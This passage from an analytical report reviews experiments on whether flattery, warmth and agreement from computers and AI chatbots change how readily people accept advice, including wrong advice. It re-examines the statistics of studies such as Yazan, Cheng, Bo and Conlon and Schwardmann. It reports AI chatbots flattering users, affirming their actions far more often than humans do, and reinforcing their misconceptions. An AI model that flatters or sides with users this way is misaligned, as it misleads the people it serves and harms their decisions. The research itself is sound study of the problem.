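A value of 0 means the advice had no effect, and 1 means the student adopted it completely. If both people are equally well informed, the sensible value is 0.5. Students who watched the fish averaged 0.27, so they gave advice too little weight, as people usually do. The grateful students averaged 0.55 and the angry ones 0.17. A second experiment with 107 people produced nearly the same figures (0.26, 0.52 and 0.18).

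The grateful students became more accurate, but only because the advice was good. Gino and Schweitzer had kept the advice within 2 to 10 pounds of the true weight. Suppose a student correctly guesses 150 pounds and the advice is 170. The student's final estimate would be about 5 pounds too high if the student gave the advice a weight of 0.27, and 11 pounds too high with a weight of 0.55. Gino and Schweitzer likewise expect gratitude to harm people who make good estimates themselves but get bad advice.

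A more serious problem is that nobody can check these numbers. After other researchers accused Gino of falsifying data in other papers, which Gino denies, a group of collaborators set up Many Co-Authors to record where the data in their joint work came from. Its entry for this paper lists Gino as involved in collecting the data for both experiments. Schweitzer reported never having access to the raw data and lacking the data needed to reproduce the results. That doesn't show that anything is wrong with the paper, but the effect is very large for a four-minute film clip and some writing, so an uncheckable result should carry little weight here.

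*Emotions in Advice Taking* (2013), a separate set of five experiments, distinguishes positive emotions about other people, such as gratitude, from positive emotions about oneself, such as pride. The two kinds affected advice taking differently, through their effects on how able the adviser seemed. Gaskell's *The conditions for sharing help in your organisation* describes what appears to be the same research: people accepted advice more readily when they felt gratitude rather than anger, and shame rather than pride.

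A compliment could make a user feel grateful or proud. A user who reads "What a smart question!" may think "how kind" or "yes, I am rather smart", and pride could make the assistant's advice seem less necessary. This is close to the idea that praise protects people by making them more confident in their own answers. The comparisons can't show whether pride has this effect, because a gap between shame and pride might mean that pride lowers acceptance, that shame raises it, or both. Still, researchers who assume that a compliment makes people grateful, and so more open to advice, may be wrong about which emotion it produces.

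Extra confidence can also keep people attached to their own mistakes. In *Set Up for a Fall*, Park, Westphal and Stern (2011) found that chief executives who received more flattery and agreement from colleagues were slower to change a failing strategy. Of the research on flattery between people, this study comes closest to showing real damage to a decision. But it is correlational, so stubborn executives may attract flatterers or drive away everyone else. It also combines flattery with agreement. And because the mistakes were the executives' own, the study has little bearing on whether flattery makes people accept errors introduced by someone else.

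### Computers that flatter

B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass at Stanford University tested whether flattery works when it comes from a computer. In their study, *Silicon sycophants* (1997), 41 people played a guessing game with a computer that gave them sincere praise, flattery or plain feedback. Miura and Nittono describe the game in *Effects of a computer's messages on the user's feeling and action selection*. The participant thought of an animal, and the computer asked yes-or-no questions and then guessed. When it guessed wrong, the participant wrote a new question to help it do better next time. In the sincere-praise and flattery groups, the computer then praised the question. Fogg and Nass told the sincere-praise group that the praise reflected the quality of their questions and told the flattery group that it did not.

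The group that knew the praise was empty responded much like the group given sincere praise. Compared with people who got plain feedback, they felt better, thought they had performed better, enjoyed the interaction more and had a higher opinion of the computer. This is evidence against the idea that a warning label would be enough to counter flattery. But with roughly 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between sincere and empty praise. It also couldn't measure acceptance of advice, because the participants were advising the computer.

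Later studies found a less consistent effect. Johnson, Gardner and Wiles (2004) used the same game and, according to a summary by Qu, Ling and colleagues (2015) in *Virtual Bystanders in a Language Lesson*, found that only people with a lot of computer experience reacted to the computer's flattery as people do to flattery from each other. According to Miura and Nittono, these experienced users felt better and rated the computer's performance more highly, but they didn't like it any more than before. This is nearly the reverse of Gordon's pattern, in which liking changed most. The stronger reaction among experienced users is also the reverse of what one would expect if people learn to ignore compliments with practice. Perhaps the explanation is that in 2004 even people who used computers all day had rarely been complimented by one, unlike today's heavy chatbot users.

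People seem to notice whether a machine's praise depends on what they did. Fujiwara and colleagues scanned the brains of 34 students as they searched for a letter on a screen and received comments from cartoon faces. One face praised fast answers and remarked on slow ones ("Excellent! But slow"). Another said "Excellent! Nice" regardless of speed. The students knew beforehand how each face behaved. The right nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward, was more active when the praise came from the face that sometimes found fault. People may therefore enjoy praise less when they get it however they perform, despite what participants in Fogg and Nass's experiment reported. However, this brain activity doesn't show whether praise makes people more likely to act on advice.

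Praise may even make a machine less credible. In *Criticism or Praise* (Bracken, Jeffres and Neuendorf, 2004), participants who got written criticism from a computer rated it as more intelligent than those who got praise did. Psychologists had already found that a harsh critic seems cleverer than someone who is full of praise. Users might therefore be more likely to believe an assistant that is a little rude.

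However, praise can also affect people's opinions of a source that had no part in it. Qu and colleagues had 26 students answer questions in a virtual English lesson while virtual classmates whispered nice or nasty things about them. Nice remarks made the students more confident of their own ability. The remarks also changed what students thought of the virtual teacher, who had stayed neutral. There was no lesson without remarks, so the nasty ones may have caused all of the differences.

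*How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) reports a second experiment, in which people gave more help to a computer that had helped them earlier than to a different computer. They also worked longer and did better work. This is evidence that people return favours to machines. It doesn't show whether flattery makes people accept claims that might be false, because the computer gave real help with a task and the request was for effort.

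### Following a flattering computer's suggestions

Eun-Ju Lee, a communication researcher at Seoul National University, ran the early experiments closest to this report's question. In them, people decided whether to follow suggestions from a computer that flattered them. In *Flattery may get computers somewhere, sometimes* (Lee, 2008), participants played a trivia game with a computer that they knew might give incorrect answers. After they chose one of four options, the computer sometimes suggested that their choice was wrong and let them answer again. It also praised some participants' performance.

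Flattery made participants more suspicious of the computer's feedback and less likely to conform to its suggestions. It improved their impressions of the computer, but only among women and only when the computer appeared as a cartoon character with text. The improvement disappeared when the computer used a synthetic voice.

*What Triggers Social Responses to Flattering Computers* (Lee, 2010) reports two further experiments on who responds to a computer's flattery and when. In the first, flattery made people who scored low on rationality less likely to accept the computer's suggestions, while people who scored high showed no such tendency. In the second, participants found the flattering computer more socially attractive, but they were also more suspicious of its claims and more likely to dismiss its answer. The added suspicion and dismissals disappeared when participants had to do another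 task at the same time.

The second experiment suggests that suspicion takes attention, as did Chan and Sengupta's result with a five-second limit. Someone asking about rice while cooking and minding a child may have no attention to spare. But distraction only removed the penalty for flattery. Lee does not report that distracted people followed the flattering computer more than the plain one, as a harmful effect would require. The first experiment is also hard to reconcile with the second. If suspicion takes careful thought, the more rational participants should have been more suspicious, but they showed no sign of it. Perhaps they ignored the compliments and judged each suggestion on its merits, while the others used a shortcut such as "never trust a flatterer".

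Miura and Nittono, at Hiroshima University, adapted the trivia game so that the computer could also criticise. Their 72 students answered 25 two-option questions, such as whether Japan's national bird is the crested ibis or the pheasant. On 18 of the questions, the computer marked the answer and added a compliment, a criticism or no comment. On the remaining seven, it suggested that the other option was right and asked the student to think again. The table gives the average results.

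| Measure | Flattering computer | Critical computer | No comments | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted, out of 7 | 1.21 | 1.33 | 2.08 | 0.15 |
| Suggestions the student thought were right, out of 7 | 3.46 | 2.83 | 2.71 | 0.23 |
| Computer's friendliness, 1 to 7 | 4.03 | 4.21 | 4.03 | 0.20 |
| Computer's responsibility, care and good sense, 1 to 7 | 3.52 | 3.60 | 4.11 | 0.01 |

Students accepted 17% of the flattering computer's suggestions and 30% of those from the computer that made no comments. The difference is not statistically significant, but it points the same way as Lee's results. The averages and their spread imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.9 fewer suggestions accepted to 0.2 more, out of seven. That leaves room for no effect at all, but very little for a large rise in acceptance. (Miura and Nittono summarise Lee's 2008 experiment as finding no effect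 on acceptance either. Lee reports a fall, and Lee's own account deserves more weight.)

Some of the students found the compliments hard to believe or annoying, and Miura and Nittono suspect that these students took them as sarcasm. After a wrong answer, for example, the computer might express surprise that someone like them had missed it, which could easily sound sarcastic. Criticism reduced acceptance almost as much as praise, so the problem may have been the repeated comments on the player, whether positive or negative. A few students also found it odd that a computer that could mark their answers would only "suggest" that some were wrong.

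Their second experiment used simpler compliments and went back to the animal game, with 50 students in the analysis. This time flattery made people calmer, but it didn't make them like the computer more and had no significant effect on how much extra data they agreed to enter for it.

In the trivia game, Miura and Nittono counted all switches together, so their total can't show whether flattery affected how well students told right suggestions from wrong ones. Each question had two options, so a suggestion to switch was wrong whenever the student's first answer was right. A separate count of switches away from right answers would have shown how often students accepted wrong advice.

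### From trivia games to AI assistants

These games probably made flattery look safer than it is in ordinary use of an assistant. Unlike the person asking about rice, the players had already given an answer when the computer contradicted them, so a compliment such as "You're doing better than average" gave them a reason to keep their own answer.

Lee's players also knew in advance that the computer might be wrong, and Miura and Nittono gave their students a similar warning. A player who has just read such a warning is ready to treat a compliment as a trick. Chatbots carry warnings too, usually in small print, but people who use an assistant every day and find it mostly right have less reason to keep them in mind. The compliments in these experiments also came from fixed lists, whereas an assistant can praise something specific the user wrote. Specific praise should sound less sarcastic and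 may be harder to dismiss.

Timing also matters. The players decided seconds after reading the suggestion, when any suspicion was fresh, while the store that used flattery gained its advantage only three days later. A combined test would give people wrong advice with and without praise, wait a few days, and then check whether they followed it.

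## Chatbot experiments that vary praise or warmth

Language models have made it much easier to test the effects of flattery, because a researcher can have a chatbot give the same advice in two different tones. Several groups have run similar experiments, but nearly all of them varied overall friendliness instead of praise alone, and most asked people how much they trusted the chatbot without checking whether they followed its wrong advice. No published experiment seems to have given people identical right and wrong advice from a modern assistant with and without a compliment. The closest is *The Decision to Verify*, in which the researchers controlled which of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

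### A warm chatbot with right and wrong answers

Yazan and colleagues wanted questions that chatbots really do get wrong. One of their six asks which non-primate animals were the first to show that they recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer is bottlenose dolphins, but a later study of Asian elephants became more famous, and chatbots sometimes name the elephants. Another asks which single man-eating animal has caused the most deaths. (It was a tigress, the Champawat tigress. The chatbot's wrong answer was a mosquito.)

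Each question had four options. Participants had to wait ten seconds before moving on and then report which option the chatbot had picked, so most of them must have read its answer. They could also send the chatbot messages, search the web or ask another AI. The researchers generated the neutral answers and had the warm chatbot rewrite them, which kept the content the same. Participants rated the warm chatbot 5.66 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78, so the study compared high warmth with moderate warmth.

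Participants rated their familiarity with the topics at only about 2 out of 7, so most probably had no firm answer of their own, like the person asking about the rice and unlike the players in the trivia games.

The praise is a worse match. "Amazing question!" normally compliments the person who asked, but here the researchers wrote the questions and the participants only read them. Participants also saw the same compliment at the top of all six answers. Any effect in this experiment therefore probably came more from the friendly manner than from flattery, and a compliment on something the user had written might have a larger effect.

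Yazan and colleagues analysed the results with logistic regression, which estimates effects on the odds of an outcome. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 75% chance means odds of 3. A coefficient of $b$ multiplies the odds by $e^b$, called the odds ratio. The coefficient for warmth was 0.72, so the warm chatbot roughly doubled the odds that a participant accepted a wrong answer ($e^{0.72} \approx 2.05$). The table gives the other results as odds ratios, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the standard errors.

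| Outcome | Coefficient for warmth (standard error) | Odds ratio | 95% interval | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting a wrong answer | 0.72 (0.33) | 2.05 | 1.08 to 3.92 | 0.030 |
| Accepting a right answer | 0.66 (0.35) | 1.93 | 0.97 to 3.84 | 0.057 |
| Accepting any answer | 0.47 (0.27) | 1.60 | 0.94 to 2.72 | 0.077 |
| Answering correctly when the chatbot was wrong | −0.29 (0.30) | 0.75 | 0.42 to 1.35 | 0.347 |
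| Answering correctly overall | 0.18 (0.15) | 1.20 | 0.89 to 1.61 | 0.225 |
| Opening an ordinary web page | −0.59 (0.88) | 0.55 | 0.10 to 3.11 | 0.502 |
| Opening another AI source | 0.24 (0.77) | 1.27 | 0.28 to 5.75 | 0.751 |

The models imply that a typical participant would accept about 35% of the neutral chatbot's wrong answers and 53% of the warm chatbot's, so doubling the odds of acceptance increases the number of accepted errors by about half. For right answers, the figures are 75% and 85%. ("Typical" means someone who received a wrong answer to their first question and was average on everything else in the models.) An 18-point rise in accepted errors would be a large effect for a change of tone, but the interval for wrong answers starts at an odds ratio of 1.08, which would raise acceptance from 35% to only 37%.

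Accuracy changed much less than acceptance. When the chatbot was wrong, a typical participant's chance of answering correctly was about 15% with the neutral version and 11% with the warm one, a difference that was not significant. Each question had four options, so people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer often chose a different wrong answer, and many of those swayed by the warm version would have been wrong anyway. In the rice question, someone who rejects the advice to leave the rice on the counter will probably put it in the fridge, so nearly everyone swayed into accepting that advice makes a mistake they would otherwise have avoided.

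The results for checking are too imprecise to rule out a substantial reduction from warmth. The interval for opening an ordinary web page runs from a tenth of the odds to three times the odds. People's habits differed so much that they obscured any effect of tone, with 82 participants opening ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 for none.

### General readiness or worse discrimination

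Yazan and colleagues report that people agreed more with the warm chatbot "specifically when it provided incorrect information". But the coefficient for wrong answers (0.72) was almost the same as the one for right answers (0.66). The *p*-value was just under the usual cut-off of 0.05 for wrong answers and just over it for right ones. This is little evidence that warmth made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

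This is a common mistake in reading statistics. A significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another do not show that the groups differ, because the two estimates may be nearly identical. To find out whether warmth affects wrong answers more than right ones, one has to test the difference itself, usually with a single model of all the answers:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta W + \gamma R + \delta WR$$

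Here $p$ is the chance that a user accepts an answer, $W$ is 1 for the warm chatbot and 0 for the neutral one, and $R$ is 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. The effect of warmth is $\beta$ for wrong answers and $\beta + \delta$ for right ones, so $\delta$ measures how much warmth changes users' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Yazan and colleagues don't report this test, but their separate results allow a rough version. The estimate of $\delta$ is 0.66 − 0.72 = −0.06. If the two results were independent, its standard error would be

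$$\sqrt{0.33^2 + 0.35^2} \approx 0.48$$

which gives a *p*-value of about 0.90. (The same people supplied both sets of answers, so the true standard error is probably smaller, but no plausible correction would make a gap of 0.06 significant.)

For a typical participant with the neutral chatbot, the log-odds of acceptance were 1.11 for right answers and −0.60 for wrong ones, a gap of 1.71. With the warm chatbot, they were 1.77 and 0.12, a gap of 1.65. On this scale, the two groups told right answers from wrong about equally well, but the log-odds of acceptance were about 0.7 higher with the warm chatbot for both kinds of answer.

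This doesn't prove that discrimination was unaffected. The 95% interval for $\delta$ runs from about −1.00 to 0.88, so warmth could have reduced the gap of 1.71 by more than half or increased it by half. The choice of scale matters too. In percentage points, the gap between right and wrong answers shrank from 40 to 32, mainly because acceptance of right answers was already high and had less room to rise. A general readiness to accept is simply the better reading of these numbers, and even that rests on modest evidence. The combined result for all answers, which tests it most directly, has an odds ratio of 1.60 and a *p*-value of 0.077. (A combined odds ratio can be smaller than both of the separate ones, because its size depends on how much other variation the model accounts for.)

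The harm from a general readiness to accept advice depends on how often the assistant is right. If it is right 80 times out of 100, the estimates for a typical participant imply that warmth leads users to accept about eight more right answers and three or four more wrong ones. If it is right only half the time, as in the experiment, they accept about five more right answers and nine more wrong ones.

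### Adjusting for what happened after exposure

The estimates also have a problem that a larger sample would not fix. Yazan and colleagues adjusted for participants' trust in chatbots, confidence in their answers and opinion of how hard each question was for the chatbot. They treated trust as an attitude that people had brought with them, but they measured it after the last question, and they asked about confidence and difficulty after each answer. Participants had already read the warm or neutral replies, which may have influenced all three ratings.

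Suppose the warm chatbot raised everyone's trust by one point. Someone in the warm group with a final trust score of 4 would have scored 3 in the neutral group. If we compare people with the same final score, the people from the warm group will be naturally more sceptical than those from the neutral group. Adjusting for final trust therefore hides the part of warmth's effect that works by increasing trust.

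The bias could also go the other way. If six rounds of "Amazing question!" made the chatbot seem less able, people would have rated the questions as harder for it and accepted fewer of its answers. Adjusting for that rating would hide the drop in acceptance and make warmth look more persuasive than it was. The rating may also be partly a result of the decision it is meant to explain, because someone who has just rejected the chatbot's answer is likely to say the question was too hard for it. The rating had the largest coefficient in the model of wrong answers (−1.87).

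The researchers also excluded anyone who chose the chatbot's answer every time and finished the survey in under five minutes. This is a reasonable way to remove people who weren't trying, but it may also remove the most over-reliant users. Comparing acceptance rates among everyone assigned to each chatbot, separately for right and wrong answers, would avoid these problems.

Yazan and colleagues suggest that warmth worked subconsciously, because only seven participants mentioned it when asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot. Four of the seven held it against the chatbot. One found the chatbot "frequently incorrect despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor". Chaiken and Ledgerwood's account of heuristics allows that the other participants were influenced without noticing, but they may also have left warmth out because it didn't matter to them.

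If warmth did raise acceptance here, the effect is the opposite of what Lee found with flattering computers. A likely reason is that Lee's players had already committed to an answer, whereas these participants saw the chatbot's answer first.

### Praise combined with agreement

Suspicion may also depend on what the chatbot does besides praising. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, for about six minutes on average. Some chatbots were warm and gave compliments such as "That's an excellent point!", while others used a neutral, professional tone. With each tone, some chatbots adopted the participant's opinion once it was clear, and others kept presenting both sides.

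Praise increased social presence, the feeling of dealing with another person, from 3.56 to 4.10 on a seven-point scale. People who felt more social presence also trusted the chatbot more. From these two results, Sun and Wang estimate that praise, by increasing social presence, raised trust in the chatbot's reliability and expertise by 0.16 points (95% interval 0.03 to 0.32) and emotional trust, such as a feeling that the chatbot would respond caringly, by 0.27 points.

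The effects are small, and the second step, from social presence to trust, is only a correlation. Sun and Wang assigned praise at random but could not assign social presence, and people who already trust chatbots may be quicker to see them as human-like. They also don't report the overall effect of praise on trust. Praise could raise trust by making the chatbot seem more human and lower it by making the chatbot seem insincere, and these effects might cancel out.

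There is some evidence of the second effect. Participants rated how authentic the chatbot seemed, again out of seven:

| Tone | Kept presenting both sides | Adopted the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |

Chatbots that adopted the user's opinion scored 0.54 points lower for authenticity when they also gave praise, while chatbots that kept presenting both sides scored 0.32 points higher when they gave praise. Each average has a standard error of about 0.2, so neither gap is reliable alone, but the difference between the two gaps was significant (*p* = 0.033). Participants who rated a chatbot as more authentic also tended to trust it more, so praise combined with a shifting opinion led to lower trust through lower perceived authenticity. Twenty-six participants who encountered that combination expressed scepticism about it, and one compared the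 chatbot to a "yes man".

The column in which the chatbot does not change its opinion is more relevant to the rice question. A user who only asks how to store rice has given the assistant no opinion to adopt, so they see no sudden change of opinion that might make them suspicious. If Sun and Wang's pattern carries over, praise may arouse the least suspicion when the assistant introduces the error itself.

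The experiment was meant to vary praise and agreement separately, but the two overlap. Sun and Wang instructed the praising chatbots to use phrases like "You're absolutely right!", which express agreement, even when the chatbots were supposed to present both sides. Participants also barely noticed the difference in tone, rating the praising chatbots 4.97 for qualities such as being complimentary and friendly, and the neutral ones 4.81. Sun and Wang report this gap as significant (*p* = 0.012), which is hard to reconcile with standard errors of 0.11 on each average.

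The experiment also could not measure over-reliance, because opinions about self-driving cars can't be marked right or wrong. Participants' attitudes did not change significantly overall. When the chatbot adopted their opinion, 67.9% of those who got praise kept or strengthened their original view, compared with 72.9% of those who didn't. When it presented both sides, the figures were 60.4% with praise and 57.1% without. Each group had roughly 56 people, so these gaps amount to two or three people.

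In the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?*, Sun says that people can often recognise excessive flattery but find it harder to detect when an assistant adopts their opinions in a neutral tone. This fits the authenticity ratings. But people can recognise flattery and still be influenced by it, as Chan and Sengupta's shoppers seem to have been a few days after reading the leaflet.

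### Tone, trust and changed minds

Other experiments vary warmth without singling out praise. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 58 people talk to versions of Google's Gemini 2.0 with three levels of warmth and three of competence. Raising competence from the lowest level to the highest increased trust by 2.3 points out of seven, while the same change in warmth increased it by 0.6. Warmth also made the chatbot seem about 0.4 points more competent. Chaiken's model depends on this step from liking to credibility.

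Warmth added about as much trust to an incompetent chatbot as to a competent one, with no sign of an interaction (*p* = 0.90). Similarly, in Yazan and colleagues' results, warmth raised acceptance whether or not acceptance was warranted. Raising warmth from low to medium produced nearly all of the gain in trust, and raising it further added almost nothing. If that holds generally, making an already friendly assistant even warmer would add little trust. However, these results are only trust ratings given after short exchanges.

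Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues, *Are generative AI agents effective personalized financial advisors?* (2025), in which users trusted an extroverted AI adviser more even though its guidance was objectively worse. This misplaced trust is closer to the danger that users will accept wrong advice. But the result concerns trust, not acceptance of the advice, and an extroverted adviser need not give compliments. Friendliness and bad advice may also occur together outside finance. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) reports that models trained to be warm make more factual errors.

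Other experiments suggest that tone can affect how people feel about an assistant without changing much else. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an objective chatbot with ordinary and sycophantic versions in two large user studies. Participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying, but the researchers detected no difference in how often people changed their opinions or in the quality of their finished writing. The sycophantic versions combined flattery with agreement, so the studies can't separate the effects of the two. Cheng and colleagues ran an experiment on agreement, and one of them told reporters that changing the chatbot's tone while keeping its content the same made no difference to the results (Fortune, 2026).

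*Trust Me, I'm a Chatbot* (Oleksa, 2026), a student experiment, measured whether people moved towards a warm chatbot's advice. The 108 participants considered four moral dilemmas, such as whether a junior accountant should report a mentor for misreporting expenses. They answered on a scale from 0 to 100, read advice that usually lay about 15 to 20 points from their own answer, and answered again. A third of them got a neutral chatbot, a third got a warm one, and the rest got one that talked about the problem as something "we" were solving together. Oleksa told the warm chatbot that being warm did not mean agreeing, a sensible precaution that few studies take.

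The average weight of advice, the measure Gino and Schweitzer used, was 0.26 with the warm chatbot and 0.19 with the neutral one. The difference was not significant, but its 95% interval runs from about −0.08 to 0.21, so a fairly large effect remains possible. Participants did not find the warm chatbot any warmer, rating it 4.04 for warmth and the neutral one 4.37, so the lack of a clear effect may mean only that the warmth didn't come across. Because the dilemmas have no right answers, the experiment can't show whether anyone moved towards a mistake.

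The median participant exchanged three turns with the warm chatbot and one with the neutral chatbot. Longer conversations were not associated with greater acceptance of advice, so a company whose users chatted more with a friendlier assistant could not conclude that they were following more of its advice.

Warmth seemed to matter more for people who were unsure of their answers. Among participants with below-average confidence in their first answers, the weight of advice was 0.28 with the warm chatbot and 0.11 with the neutral one (*p* = 0.031). Among more confident participants, it was 0.23 with the warm chatbot and 0.26 with the neutral one. Oleksa made about sixteen such comparisons and warns that none would remain statistically significant after correcting for that many, so this difference could easily be chance. But it matches Edward Jones's prediction that flattery works best on people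 in doubt. Oleksa also recorded confidence before participants saw the advice, which avoids the problem with Yazan and colleagues' adjustments.

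## Chatbot experiments that vary agreement with the user

Researchers have run larger experiments on chatbots that agree with their users than on chatbots that praise them. Most of these experiments concern views that users already hold, so they are only indirect evidence about flattery and about errors that a chatbot introduces. While preparing a debugging experiment for *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) found that a highly sycophantic chatbot behaved much like a less sycophantic one when pilot participants asked open questions, such as what was wrong with the code. Such questions gave the chatbot no view to agree with, so the researchers had participants write down their own hypotheses before asking for help.

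The results also seem to conflict. In several experiments, agreement made people more confident or left their mistakes uncorrected. But in the experiment that covered the most kinds of decision, ordinary sycophantic advice made people slightly more accurate.

### Interpersonal conflicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the best-known evidence of harm, from three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Forum readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. In one dispute, a man had announced his wife's pregnancy at a family Christmas, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Participants then read an AI reply that either defended or criticised the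 person who had asked. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either took their side or opposed them.

Participants who got the sycophantic replies rated themselves as more in the right and were less willing to apologise or make amends. The differences on seven-point scales were:

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
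|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with tone also varied | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply attributed to a person or an AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own dispute, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

These are large effects for one reply or a short chat, but they come from comparing two extremes. In the live experiment, Cheng and colleagues instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. If people would have rated themselves 5 out of 7 without any advice, a gap of about one point could mean that the sycophantic chatbot raised the rating to 6, or that the critical one lowered it to 4. It is impossible to tell which without a group that got no advice. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

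It is also unclear how many participants in the live experiment ended up mistaken, because the researchers deliberately asked for conflicts in which either side might have a reasonable case. Some of the people who became more confident may have been right. For the imagined disputes, there was at least a crowd's verdict on who was right.

In the live chats, the sycophantic chatbot invited users to consider the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its replies, much less often than the critical chatbot did, according to an earlier version of the paper under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Users may have become surer partly because the sycophantic chatbot so rarely did this.

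### What "49% more often" means

Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 leading AI models and report that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". This figure is a difference in percentage points, not a relative increase such as from 40 actions approved by humans to about 60 approved by the models.

In the earlier version, human advisers approved of the user's action in 39.1% of their replies to general requests for advice, while the models approved in about 87% on average. The models therefore approved more than twice as often, a gap of 48 percentage points. On the forum posts where readers had blamed the poster, the models approved in 51% of cases. The human rate for those posts was zero by definition, so a relative increase can't be calculated. According to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, the 49% covers these two sets of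 questions. Averaging the two gaps gives roughly that number.

For general advice, the percentages also leave out replies that neither clearly approved nor disapproved, which made up 57% to 86% of replies depending on the model. When Cheng and colleagues counted all replies, most models still gave explicit approval more often than humans, but two of the 11 gave it less often.

### Debugging, politics and finding a rule

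Bo and colleagues measured performance on a task with right answers. They asked 24 undergraduates who were new to machine learning to repair two faulty prediction models, one with each of two chatbots. Each model contained four planted errors, such as training data with far more examples of one category than the other. Out of the students' view, a separate AI system used the solutions to identify each student's mistaken beliefs. Both chatbots received this information, but one had instructions to support the student's beliefs anyway.

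Students using the less sycophantic chatbot achieved 49% of the possible improvement on average, while those using the sycophantic one achieved 5%, which was not distinguishable from no improvement. Improvement was measured by F1 score, which combines the share of relevant cases a model finds with the share of its flagged cases that are relevant. Over-reliance made up about 47% of the students' work with the sycophantic chatbot and 3% with the less sycophantic one. One student said, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

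The students did not follow the sycophantic chatbot more readily, however. They relied on both chatbots about equally and brought similar numbers of misconceptions to each, but the sycophantic one gave them much more bad advice to follow. The experiment is therefore good evidence that agreement can lead to over-reliance, but not that it makes people less critical. The rice example is about a different effect, in which flattery would make people more likely to accept the same wrong advice.

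The comparison also favours the less sycophantic chatbot, because it had help from a model that was given the answers. An ordinary assistant would probably catch fewer misconceptions. Every student used a chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show whether the sycophantic chatbot was worse than no chatbot.

Of the 24 students, 12 noticed no difference between the two chatbots. Another five noticed only other differences, such as formatting or depth of explanation, so 17 missed the sycophancy. They did notice some of its effects, though, since they thought the less sycophantic chatbot had given them more alternative ideas and improved their models more.

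For political attitudes, the evidence of harm is weaker for ordinary assistants than for specially instructed ones. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* cites experiments by Rathje and colleagues (2025) in which conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's political attitudes more extreme and more certain. But Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the standard models in those experiments had no effect, and that models explicitly instructed to be sycophantic or the opposite shifted attitudes only some of the time.

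Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, found that even an ordinary model can make it harder for people to find the right answer. They adapted a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, in which people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to discover the rule behind them. In Wason's version, the rule is that the numbers increase. Many people guess "even numbers going up by two" and test it with 8, 10, 12. Those numbers fit both their guess and the real rule, so they grow more confident without learning whether the guess is right. A chatbot that supplies examples to suit the user's guess has the same effect. People who instead saw random examples of the true rule discovered it about five times as often.

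The chatbot in this puzzle can mislead the user with only true examples, because it chooses them based on the user's guess. Similarly, the sycophantic chatbot in the conflict experiment rarely brought up the other person's perspective.

### Sycophantic advice compared with no advice

Conlon and Schwardmann compared decisions made with and without a chatbot, which most other experiments don't do. They had 1,510 Americans each make ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger, how much tax someone owed, or how to invest. In 24 of the 30 tasks, the decision could affect what people were paid. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided straight away or chatted for about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one before deciding. The more sycophantic chatbot had instructions to help them feel confident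 about their leaning.

The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, and it was more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks. Of the considerations the more sycophantic chatbot raised, 77% supported the user's leaning.

To measure the effect on decisions, Conlon and Schwardmann estimated

$$\text{choice} = \alpha + \beta_0 U + \beta_1 TU + \beta_2 TD + \varepsilon$$

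where $U$ is 1 for people leaning towards a higher number, $D$ is 1 for people leaning towards a lower one, and $T$ is 1 for people who chatted first. The chat moves the first group by $\beta_1$ and the second by $\beta_2$, so it changes the gap between them by $\beta_1 - \beta_2$. If sycophancy drives people further in the direction they already lean, the gap should grow.

The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between people leaning high and people leaning low. It moved the first group down by 0.113 standard deviations and the second up by 0.103, a combined 0.22. Without a chat, the gap was about one standard deviation, so the advice closed roughly a fifth of it. If people inclined to be generous would send a stranger $1.80 and people inclined to be selfish would send $0.80, an effect of this size would reduce the difference from $1.00 to about 79 cents.

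A narrower gap isn't always an improvement, because there is no correct amount to give a stranger. Tasks with right answers provide better evidence of benefit. On those tasks, chatting with the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, a small average gain, and some people could easily have done worse.

With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was only 0.03 standard deviations narrower than with no chat, a difference that could be chance. The extra sycophancy undid most of the convergence, but it didn't make people more extreme than they would have been without a chat.

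This surprised experts. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% expected sycophantic advice to widen the gap. (The survey had just asked them about sycophancy, which may have made them more pessimistic.)

A likely explanation is that the chatbot still told people useful things. About 38% of its considerations did not support the user. Choices converged more in conversations where it raised more objective facts and, on tasks with right answers, where it mentioned a number close to the correct one. These correlations may not be causal, because what the chatbot brings up depends partly on what the user writes. Extra time to think is a less convincing explanation, because the time people spent chatting was unrelated to convergence.

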